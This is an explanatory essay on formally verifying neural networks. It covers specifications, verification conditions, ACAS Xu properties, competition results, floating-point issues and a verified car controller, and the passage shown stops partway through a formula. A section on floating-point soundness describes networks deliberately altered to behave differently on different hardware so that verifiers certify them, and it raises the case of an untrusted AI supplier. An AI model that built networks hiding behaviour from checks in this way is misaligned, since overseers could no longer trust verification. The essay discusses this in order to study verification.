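# Verifying very large neural networks: can people write the formal conditions, or must another system generate them?

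## What must be written down before a network can be verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement on every input in a stated set. Testing checks only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Engineers have long applied formal verification to circuits and ordinary software, and since about 2010 researchers have also applied it to neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. These programs get their behaviour from training on data rather than from instructions that a person wrote.

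Using another AI system to generate the formal conditions for a very large network may be circular. The idea arises because nobody can read billions of parameters, which may suggest that nobody can write the conditions either. But if the second system must be about as capable as the first, its output needs checking just as much. And a system that could state exactly what the network should compute could perhaps have built the network from that statement in the first place.

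How much of this worry is justified depends on whether "the formal conditions" means the specification, the verification condition, the intermediate proof steps or the proof. People normally write some of these, and simple programs compute others.

### A small network and its verification condition

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit multiplies each incoming number by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias) to get a total z, and applies a simple function to z. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), so a negative total becomes 0 and any other total is unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters. A "7-billion-parameter model" has 7 billion of them.

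Here is a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, x − 1)
y  = h1 − h2
```

It has seven parameters: four weights (1, 1, 1 and −1) and three biases (0, −1 and 0). Suppose someone wants the output to stay between 0 and 1 whenever the input lies between 0 and 3:

```
for every x:  if 0 ≤ x ≤ 3  then  0 ≤ y ≤ 1
```

This line is a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. The "if" part is its precondition and the "then" part is its postcondition. A person normally writes it, since it records what somebody wants. It contains no weights and doesn't mention h1 or h2. It is a partial specification because it gives a necessary property without fixing the whole behaviour. A network that always outputs 0 would satisfy it, as would one that outputs x/3, so nobody could recover the original network from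 it.

The verification condition is the logical formula, computed from the network and the specification together, whose truth means that the network satisfies the specification. Its general shape, as Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes it, is "(precondition ∧ neural network) ⟹ postcondition", where ∧ stands for "and" and the arrow for "implies". Each ReLU turns into a pair of if-then constraints. For the small network the whole thing is:

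```
for all real numbers x, h1, h2, y:

(   0 ≤ x  ∧  x ≤ 3
  ∧ (x > 0      ⟹  h1 = x)      ∧  (x ≤ 0      ⟹  h1 = 0)
  ∧ (x − 1 > 0  ⟹  h2 = x − 1)  ∧  (x − 1 ≤ 0  ⟹  h2 = 0)
  ∧ y = h1 − h2   )
⟹  ( 0 ≤ y  ∧  y ≤ 1 )
```

The first line inside the brackets is the precondition, and the last line of the formula is the postcondition. Everything in between is a copy of the network.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove this formula or to find an input that breaks it. Since there are infinitely many values of x, it can't go through them one by one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual way round this: negate the condition and pass the negation to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The negation here is:

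```
there are real numbers x, h1, h2, y such that

    0 ≤ x  ∧  x ≤ 3
  ∧ (x > 0      ⟹  h1 = x)      ∧  (x ≤ 0      ⟹  h1 = 0)
  ∧ (x − 1 > 0  ⟹  h2 = x − 1)  ∧  (x − 1 ≤ 0  ⟹  h2 = 0)
  ∧ y = h1 − h2
  ∧ ( y < 0  ∨  y > 1 )
```

with ∨ for "or". If no such numbers exist, the original formula is true and the network has the property. If the solver does find some, the x among them is a counterexample, an input on which the network violates the specification. In this case none exist, as a little bounding and case-splitting will confirm. But suppose retraining moved one bias, so that the second unit computed max(0, x − 2). Then x = 2 gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 2, which is a counterexample. The specification is the same as before, character for character. The verification condition differs in a single constant, and it has gone from true to false.

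Proving a condition also takes intermediate steps, such as bounds, invariants or lemmas, which a person or a system must supply. For ReLU networks these are mostly bounds on individual units. Albarghouthi explains that most of the difficulty comes from the either/or in each ReLU, and that without any either/or the problem is solvable in polynomial time. A bound helps by showing that a unit is always on, or always off, for the inputs in question, which removes that unit's either/or. Network verifiers usually compute such bounds themselves, whereas people have had to supply many of the equivalent steps when verifying ordinary software.

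The proof is the finished chain of reasoning, and a program normally finds it. A proof checker, a much smaller program, can then confirm each step, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved.

### What grows with the network

The specification would still be one line about x and y if the small network had a thousand more layers. The verification condition would grow, but only linearly with the size of the network, according to Albarghouthi, because each unit and each connection gets its own piece of formula. In a ReLU network, each extra unit adds one constraint (in two halves, as above) and each extra weight adds one coefficient.

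The verification condition of a large language model is too long to write by hand. Writing out 7 billion coefficients at one per second, without stopping, would take a person about 222 years. A program can write the condition instead, using a fixed rule to copy the coefficients into the formula from the file that stores the network.

A property that takes one line in mathematical notation can become much longer in the languages that verifiers read. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the user supplies the network in one file and the property in another, written in a format called VNN-LIB. Its example is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. For an image classifier with 792 inputs and 10 classes, this takes a couple of thousand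 lines of VNN-LIB, because the format has no way to refer to a whole list of numbers at once. The user also has to negate the property by hand before writing it down, which is easy to get wrong. The length depends on how many inputs and outputs the network has, not on how many parameters it has, and newer specification languages, such as CAISAR and Vehicle, allow something close to the one-line form.

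Copying is not always exact, either, because many networks replace ReLU with smooth functions that linear arithmetic can't express, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One remedy Albarghouthi gives is to cover the curve with boxes. For z between 0 and 1, for example, the formula lets the output be anything from 0.5 to about 0.73. The formula then allows everything the network can do and some things it can't, so a proof from it still holds for the network, but an apparent counterexample may be a false alarm. Using more boxes reduces false alarms but makes the formula longer. The translation still follows a mechanical rule that requires no understanding of what the network is for.

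### Programs that compute verification conditions

These ideas are much older than deep learning. Hoare (1969) stated that the consequences of running a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. This also applies to a trained network, whose text is its layers and parameters. People can't read that text, but deducing its consequences doesn't require them to.

The method goes back to Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), which represents a program as a flowchart and attaches to each arrow a proposition that must hold whenever the computation passes along it. For each type of command, Floyd gave a rule for constructing what he already called a "verification condition". Proving the condition for every command proves the propositions for the whole flowchart. Floyd also saw that most of the propositions could be filled in automatically. The programmer would only have to annotate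 the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would try to do the rest.

The loops are where people remained necessary. A factorial program, which Boyer and Moore, in *Program Verification*, a survey from the 1980s, use as their illustration, shows why. The program starts with a number N0, sets N to N0 and A to 1, and then, as long as N is not 0, multiplies A by N and lowers N by 1. At the end A should equal N0!, the factorial of N0. Nobody knows in advance how many times the loop will run, so a proof can't simply follow it round. It needs a loop invariant, a relation that is true each time the computation comes back to the top. A × N! = N0! will do. There are then three verification conditions:

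- the relation holds at the start, because 1 × N0! = N0!;
- one pass preserves it, because (N × A) × (N − 1)! = A × N!;
- when N reaches 0 it gives the answer, because A × 0! = A.

A program can generate all three once it has the invariant. Somebody has to think of the invariant first.

Boyer and Moore credit the first mechanical verification system to J. C. King, a student of Floyd's, whose thesis dates from 1969. *Automatic Program Verification I* (Igarashi, London and Luckham, 1973) described VCG, or Verification Condition Generator, a working program for a subset of Pascal. VCG is strikingly simple, because it just applies a list of inference rules repeatedly, without analysing the program deeply. The paper warned that the conditions VCG produced might be unprovable unless the user supplied "certain crucial assertions", such as an invariant for each loop.

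Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, also distinguished routine steps from those that need invention. His method works backwards from the desired result to the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee that result. For an assignment, this means replacing the variable in the desired result with the expression assigned to it. He thought that designing a branch had become fairly straightforward, but that a loop still required "the invention" of an invariant and of a quantity that shrinks on every pass.

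Dijkstra's rule works on the two-unit network without any invention at all. Start from 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and substitute for y, then for h2, then for h1. The result is 0 ≤ max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) ≤ 1, and the verification condition is that 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 implies it. (In a deep network, plain substitution would copy each unit's expression into every unit that uses it, and the formula would explode. Giving each unit its own variable, as in the longer version above, prevents this.)

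This works because the network has no loop of unknown length. Even recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same units repeatedly, loop only once for each item in the input, as Albarghouthi points out, so a program can unroll the loop into ordinary layers. Chatbots are slightly harder because a language model runs once for each fragment of text it produces, and the number of runs depends on what it produces. A property of whole answers therefore needs a cap on their length before a program can unroll the loop. With that cap, generating the verification condition for a network is easier than it was for a Pascal program in 1973.

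If we take the question literally, the long-standing answer is that another system produces these conditions. That system is a rule-following program that cannot build a neural network, so using it is not circular. It does belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. The trusted base also includes the assumption that the network computes with exact real numbers. Real hardware rounds, and Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network proved robust in exact arithmetic may not be robust once rounding is included. Boyer and Moore report that engineers often asked them whether anyone had verified the verifier. One remedy they mention is to run its output through a primitive but trusted proof checker.

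Having the conditions is far from having proved them. When Boyer and Moore wrote, the largest mechanically verified program was a communications interface of just over 4,200 lines, which required about 2,600 verification conditions. They complained that such formulas look like neither the program nor the specification, so when one fails, the user must work out which of the two is wrong. In *On Correct Program Technology*, Schwartz (1977) counted between 400 and 700 papers on proving programs correct and judged that practical tools had still been slow to come, essentially because of cost. The current disputes about networks are over who supplies the steps that make a proof practical and, above all, who writes the specification.

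### Large in parameters, broad in task

People who say that a network is too big to specify may mean that it has too many parameters or that its task is too broad. A task is broad when the network must handle varied situations and it is hard to say what counts as handling them correctly.

A network's size doesn't determine how hard its specification is to write. If a network with 7 billion parameters read a dozen pressure gauges and set a valve, an engineer could write down that the valve must open whenever any gauge exceeds some limit. That sentence would be no longer than for a network with seven parameters, though it would be harder to prove. A tiny network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might have a verification condition that fits on a few pages, but nobody can formally write the specification "answer *cat* exactly when the picture shows a cat", because nobody has a definition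 of a cat in terms of pixels. Albarghouthi calls proving full correctness for such tasks unrealistic, and says that people use deep learning for them precisely because they can't capture them mathematically. Xie and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who could write a specification for recognising stop signs could turn it into a detection program and skip the machine learning.

That remark is the most convincing form of the circularity worry, and it applies to specifications that define the whole task. Partial specifications often avoid it. A robot in a factory must not exceed a given speed. A network that describes scenes must not report that A is on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A. A loan model's answer must not change when only the applicant's sex changes. People can write all of these as constraints on inputs and outputs, and none would help much in building these systems.

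A partial specification is not guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that it captures what the people who asked for it meant. "Do not help anyone build a weapon" is clear enough to a human reader, but there is no agreed way to translate it into inequalities over a language model's inputs and outputs. Language models are large both in their number of parameters and in the range of behavior to be specified, which is probably why people confuse the two problems. More computing power and better proof methods may help with the number of parameters, but they won't provide definitions of "weapon" and "help".

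## Aircraft collision avoidance: properties written by hand

The standard example of a network with hand-written specifications comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. It takes measurements of the drone and of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

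The developers first used a lookup table that listed an advisory for each situation, which they produced by solving a large optimisation problem. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to replace it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of an early prototype of these networks.

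People already had the whole ACAS Xu task in a table, but they still wanted a network because it was smaller. This counts against the argument that anyone who can specify a whole task doesn't need a network.

### Ten properties for 45 networks

The system works from seven measurements. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, only select which network to use. With five possible advisories and nine time values, that makes 45 networks. Each network reads the other five measurements:

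- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading, in radians;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, in radians;
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder, in feet per second.

The network outputs a score for each advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers of 50. It has 13,305 weights and biases: 300 for the first hidden layer, 12,750 for the other five and 255 for the outputs.

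Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, and it forbids the advisory "clear of conflict":

```
for every ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int:

if    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800  ∧  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06  ∧  ψ ≥ 3.10
      ∧  v_own ≥ 980  ∧  v_int ≥ 960
then  min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < clear
```

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.10 radians means the two aircraft are flying in almost exactly opposite directions. The property covers 42 of the networks. It excludes three that apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, presumably because "clear of conflict" may then be the right advisory.

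Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds of remaining vertical separation. If the intruder is behind the drone on the right and flying in roughly the same direction, the network must either continue with "weak left" or give the all-clear:

```
if    0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760  ∧  −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π  ∧  −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1
      ∧  600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200  ∧  600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
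then  min(clear, weak left) ≤ min(weak right, strong left, strong right)
```

People could write these properties because the network has only five inputs, and each has a physical meaning. A range of distances, angles and speeds describes a situation that an engineer can picture and judge. Neither formula includes any of the 300 hidden units, so it doesn't matter that nobody understands them.

The properties are also quite modest. Property 3 describes a situation in which the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and it requires only that the network not output "clear". None of the ten properties states that the aircraft won't collide. Whether they collide depends on how they move over a series of advisories, so proving that they are safe over unlimited time requires reasoning about their motion as well as the network.

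### Bounds and case splits

The two-unit network from the background section is small enough to show how a verifier works. It computes h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, x − 1) and y = h1 − h2, and the specification requires 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 whenever 0 ≤ x ≤ 3. The cheapest method is to push intervals through the network, one step at a time:

```
x            lies between   0 and 3
h1           lies between   0 and 3
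x − 1        lies between  −1 and 2
h2           lies between   0 and 2
y = h1 − h2  lies between  −2 and 3
```

The last line is true but useless, because it allows values of y outside the required range. The lower bound of −2 combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, and no single x produces both.

The intervals do help with one thing. Since x is never negative, h1 is always equal to x, so that unit's either/or disappears. Only h2 is in doubt, and the verifier can split the problem into two cases:

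- If x ≤ 1, the second unit is off. Then h2 = 0 and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x ≥ 1, the second unit is on. Then h2 = x − 1 and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The property holds in both cases, so the verifier has proved it. The second case needs a little algebra as well as the split, because intervals alone would still give only −1 ≤ y ≤ 3.

Two undecided units may produce four cases, and n units may produce 2ⁿ. For 300 units, that number has 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. One run of the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, but to show that there is none, the verifier has to account for every case.

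### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. The search may temporarily assign a unit an output that doesn't match its input, and then repairs the mismatch. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, and the team often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

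Earlier dedicated tools had coped with networks of 10 to 20 hidden units. General-purpose solvers did badly on ACAS Xu too. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, two of them solved nothing, two solved two questions each and one solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. The ten real properties were much harder:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
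|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: not "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 hours |
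| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
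| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

For property 1, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. The computation took days in total. Reluplex could not resolve property 7, probably because that property's precondition covers the network's entire input range.

The two failures had different explanations. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault in the network, whose output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. With property 2, people decided afterwards that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. The formula was precise and easy to read, but it required something its users turned out not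 to need. So a hand-written specification can be unfaithful even for a network with five inputs, and in this case it took a verifier to reveal the problem.

### Robustness, a template for every input

Few networks have inputs as convenient as these. An image classifier reads thousands of pixel values, and hardly anything useful can be said about pixel number 4,000 on its own. The usual substitute is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if

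```
for every x′:  if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i,  then  label(x′) = label(x)
```

where i runs over all the inputs. For an image, this means that nobody can change the classification by altering each pixel by at most δ. A person writes this template once. A program then fills in an image, its label and a value of δ, and produces a complete specification. It can do the same for ten thousand images without anyone looking at a single one.

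Katz and colleagues tried the template on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points. Proof time depended heavily on δ. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1. For another, the network was robust with δ = 0.025 but not with δ = 0.05. They concluded that people would have to set acceptable thresholds separately for different inputs.

The template doesn't require the original label to be correct, so a network that confidently labels a cat as a dog can still satisfy it. In practice, people usually apply it to images that the network gets right. It doesn't cover images that aren't close to one on the list. It also covers only changes of at most δ per pixel, and tilting the camera slightly may alter many pixels by much more than that. There are specifications for camera movement too, but one set in the competition described below allows shifts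 of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Katz and colleagues also described a global version, which requires similar scores for any two nearby inputs. Its verification condition contains two copies of the network, and they could prove it only for small networks.

### How large a network can tools check now?

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The next year's report, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, covers 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions in all. Some of the networks were:

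| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Specification | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | every point in a box gets the same class | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | the ten properties | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | local robustness | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | local robustness | 100 seconds |
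| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | output above or below a given number | about 10 minutes |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | robustness to changes in one pixel, several or all | about 20 minutes |

Verification has progressed enough that all 186 questions about ACAS Xu now share a total time limit of six hours, which is less than Reluplex needed for property 3 alone.

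The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit with straight lines instead of intervals. In the two-unit network, x − 1 ≤ h2 ≤ 2x/3 for x between 0 and 3. Since y = x − h2, this gives x/3 ≤ y ≤ 1, which proves the property without any split. The choice of lines matters. Using the flat line 0 as the lower bound on h2 is also valid, but it gives only y ≤ x, which allows values up to 3. α,β-CROWN adjusts its lines automatically to tighten the bounds, does this on a graphics processor, and splits when the lines aren't enough to prove the property.

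In the 2026 competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This 94% success rate can't be generalized to all networks, because the people who propose questions choose ones that are neither trivial nor hopeless, and they often shrink the networks first. VGGNet16 was the largest network entered, but its entry doesn't show that tools can verify networks of that size. The counts are totals over all the networks, so they don't show how many of the 18 questions about VGGNet16 ended in a proof.

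A set of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers gives a better idea of how much computation verification takes. Researchers had trained these classifiers specifically to make robustness easier to prove. With up to 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of the questions overall and 14% for the worst network. The training also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard network for the larger of two perturbation sizes got 57% of test images right, and the verifier could certify only 35%.

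The parameter count is a rough guide to difficulty at best. Another set of verification problems comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units that bounds can't settle. This makes the proof harder even though the specification stays the same. Difficulty depends mostly on how many units remain undecided over the inputs in question, so a small network with a wide precondition can be harder to verify than a large one with a narrow precondition.

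### Who checks the verifier?

Competition organisers need to know when a tool is wrong, but for most questions nobody knows the answer beforehand. Ladner and colleagues therefore require a tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, which the organisers can check by running it through the network. A claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For some questions the designers do know the answer, because they planted well-hidden counterexamples to catch unsound verifiers, and the organisers plan to explore using such known answers to settle disagreements. Tools gain 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

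The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers created over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It scored 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344, and it isn't on the competition's list of tools with incorrect results, although several older tools are. This is decent evidence that an AI system can write a useful verifier, but people still have to trust the code. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a proof checker could confirm.

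### Language models

Verification of language models is far behind. The competition's entry for text is the sentence classifier in the table, which concerns whether a chatbot recognises medical queries and people asking if it is a robot. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies the list, which has about 4,000 parameters.

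Another AI system supplies part of the specifications. Programs introduce typing errors and change words, and a language model called Vicuna rephrases whole sentences. A further program draws the smallest box around the lists of numbers that represent the resulting sentences, and the specification requires every point in the box to get the same class. The proof covers the whole box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but it doesn't cover a paraphrase that Vicuna didn't generate if that paraphrase falls outside the box.

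Language models use an architecture called the transformer. The competition's purpose-built transformers classify small images, have two or three layers and are roughly 90,000 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint on ZonoGPT, which is intended for large GPT models, but no question in the competition involves a model near that size.

People can verify larger networks if they accept a weaker guarantee. NNV, a tool that entered in both years, has an option based on conformal prediction. It runs the network on a sample of inputs and derives bounds that hold with a stated probability for inputs drawn in the same way. This scales much better, but it doesn't rule out rare bad inputs, which an adversary would search for.

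It is also easy to prove properties that don't depend on what the network has learned. For example, a language model's last step converts its scores into probabilities for the next piece of text, and this step forces each probability to lie between 0 and 1. The proof covers only that step, so it would hold for a model with a trillion parameters, even if its weights were random.

All this largely supports a claim Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Speaking for himself rather than his employer, he said that even a model with a few billion parameters is "wildly larger than formal verification tools can usefully verify". Two years later, the largest network in the competition has about a fiftieth as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model, and the questions asked about it concern small changes to individual pictures. He still seems to be right about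 proofs of learned behaviour that cover every input in a region. But his claim is about finding proofs, and it gives no reason to think that people can't write the specification.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that conclusions assuming exact real numbers would be "completely irrelevant", because computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. This objection would apply even to a small network.

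One difficulty is that the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs that the computer processes together, and on parallel hardware it may vary from run to run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the network as actually run. They deliberately altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it got 98.11% of test images right in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. They tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds, and each certified altered networks whose hidden behaviour it should have caught. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because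 it would only describe the real-number network more accurately.

"Completely irrelevant" still seems too strong to me as a description of ordinary cases, so it helps to separate them from hostile ones.

 

An honestly trained network will normally differ only slightly from its real-number version. The property still holds if the proof leaves a margin larger than that difference, but someone has to establish how large the difference can be. The attack matters most when users don't trust the network's supplier, which could be another AI system.

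Szász and colleagues offer no practical verifier that closes the gap, and they expect that one would have to make strong assumptions about the computer. If the computer always uses the same order of operations and the same rounding, a verifier can follow the same steps and could produce certificates that hold exactly for 32-bit arithmetic. The competition's organisers have dealt with a smaller part of the problem. Since 2026, they have run every counterexample in one fixed software environment, though they admit that borderline cases might come out differently elsewhere.

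### Which costs grew with the parameters

VGGNet16 has about ten thousand times as many parameters as ACAS Xu. The verification condition grows in proportion, which takes more computer memory but no more human work. Size mainly makes the proof harder to find, because larger networks usually have more undecided units, and each one can double the number of cases.

The effort of writing the specification doesn't follow this pattern. The largest of the lattice networks in the competition has 67 million parameters, and its specification says that if both inputs lie between −2 and 2, the output stays on one side of a given number. That is shorter than property 3 of ACAS Xu, for a network with some 5,000 times as many parameters. (These networks are artificial, and many of their weights are zero.)

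A large number of inputs isn't necessarily an obstacle either. Another set of questions concerns networks with up to 402 inputs that predict how to run an electricity grid. Engineers could still specify that the power at each node must balance and that lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits, give or take a set tolerance. Each input is the demand for power at a known place, so engineers can base the specification on the laws of electricity. No comparable laws govern the 150,528 pixel values that VGGNet16 takes as input.

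## Steering a car and separating aircraft: conditions derived from a proof about the whole system

The ten ACAS Xu properties describe sensible behaviour in particular situations, but they don't guarantee that two aircraft won't collide. Another approach is to start from the outcome people care about and use a proof about the whole system to deduce what the network must do to guarantee it. Those requirements become the network's specification, so the method doesn't need a second trained model to produce it.

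### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) illustrate Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks, with a small example adapted from a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car travels along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. An imperfect sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line. At every time step, a neural network takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The safety claim is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

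To prove this, a person first has to write a model of how the car moves:

```
new wind      =  wind + shift                    where |shift| ≤ 1
new position  =  position + velocity + new wind
new reading   =  new position + error            where |error| ≤ 0.25
new velocity  =  velocity + network(new reading, old reading)
```

The car starts on the centre line with no wind and no sideways velocity, and the road runs from −3 to 3. Daggitt and colleagues wrote the model in Agda, a proof assistant (a program in which people write proofs and the computer checks every step). They proved the claim by induction, showing that a car that has been safe so far will still be safe one step later. That step works for any network that satisfies the following condition, where x is the current reading and y the previous one:

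```
for all x, y:  if  |x| ≤ 3.25  ∧  |y| ≤ 3.25
               then  |network(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25
```

A little algebra shows where the numbers come from. Call the previous position p and the current one q. With the same wind and no steering, the car would move by q − p again, so its next position is 2q − p, plus the network's output, plus the shift in the wind. The network sees only readings, so put q = x − e and p = y − d, where e and d are the sensor errors. The next position is then

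```
(network(x, y) + 2x − y)  −  2e  +  d  +  shift
```

The bracketed term is less than 1.25 in size, the two errors add at most 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road. The other number, 3.25, is the largest reading that a car on the road can produce.

This condition has the same role as the loop invariant's consequences in the factorial program, and a person found it by working out what the induction required. But it also reveals a working controller that needs no training, because a program that always outputs y − 2x makes the bracket exactly 0. This seems to confirm the worry about circularity. In an earlier paper, also called *Vehicle*, which contains the original version of the example, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) admit that the problem is hardly challenging and that their network of over 20,000 units is "complete overkill".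 They point out, however, that a realistic car would also have to pass certain waypoints or avoid certain regions, so the network would need more inputs while the safety claim stayed the same. The formula y − 2x keeps the car on the road but doesn't account for these other requirements.

### From the condition to the verifier and back

The network doesn't work in metres. Before the readings reach it, a program rescales them from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1. The user writes both the condition and this rescaling in Vehicle, and the Vehicle compiler turns them into two queries for Marabou, a network verifier. With the second rearranged slightly, they are:

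```
Query 1:   0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625  ∧  0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625
           ∧  16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75

Query 2:   0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625  ∧  0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625
           ∧  16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≥ 5.25
```

Here x0 and x1 are the rescaled readings and y0 is the network's output. The compiler negated the condition and split it into two queries, one for each side of the permitted range, so the network passes if Marabou finds no solution to either.

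A road position of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 after rescaling, a number nobody would recognise as a position. Daggitt and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Without a common language, users write the specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and then judge informally that the versions mean the same thing. Vehicle generates all three from one text. The training version is a formula that measures how badly a network breaks the condition, so that training can reduce the violation. This is useful because networks often fail to learn such properties from data alone. It doesn't guarantee success, so Marabou still has to check the result.

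Vehicle must then pass the result back to Agda, which can't realistically hold the network. The largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant have a few hundred units. Vehicle therefore writes an Agda file in which the network is a function whose contents are hidden. When Agda checks the file, it calls Vehicle to look up the stored verification result and compare a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the network file with the one it recorded. If someone has retrained the network since, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails.

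| Part | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
| Model of the car, wind and sensor | a person |
| Safety claim | a person |
| Inductive proof, and the condition it requires | a person, with Agda checking the steps |
| Rescaling of the inputs | a person |
| Marabou queries, training formula, Agda file | the Vehicle compiler |
| The network's weights | training |
| Result that the network meets the condition | Marabou |

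Agda accepts the last line without checking it, so the proof relies on both Marabou and the Vehicle compiler being correct. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translation into queries is correct, but they have not proved this for the translation into Agda. The whole argument also assumes exact real numbers.

In a later paper, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the general pattern as two statements. N is the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the model of the world, Φ the safety claim and ψ the condition on the network:

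```
1.   ψ(N)
2.   for every f:  if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))
```

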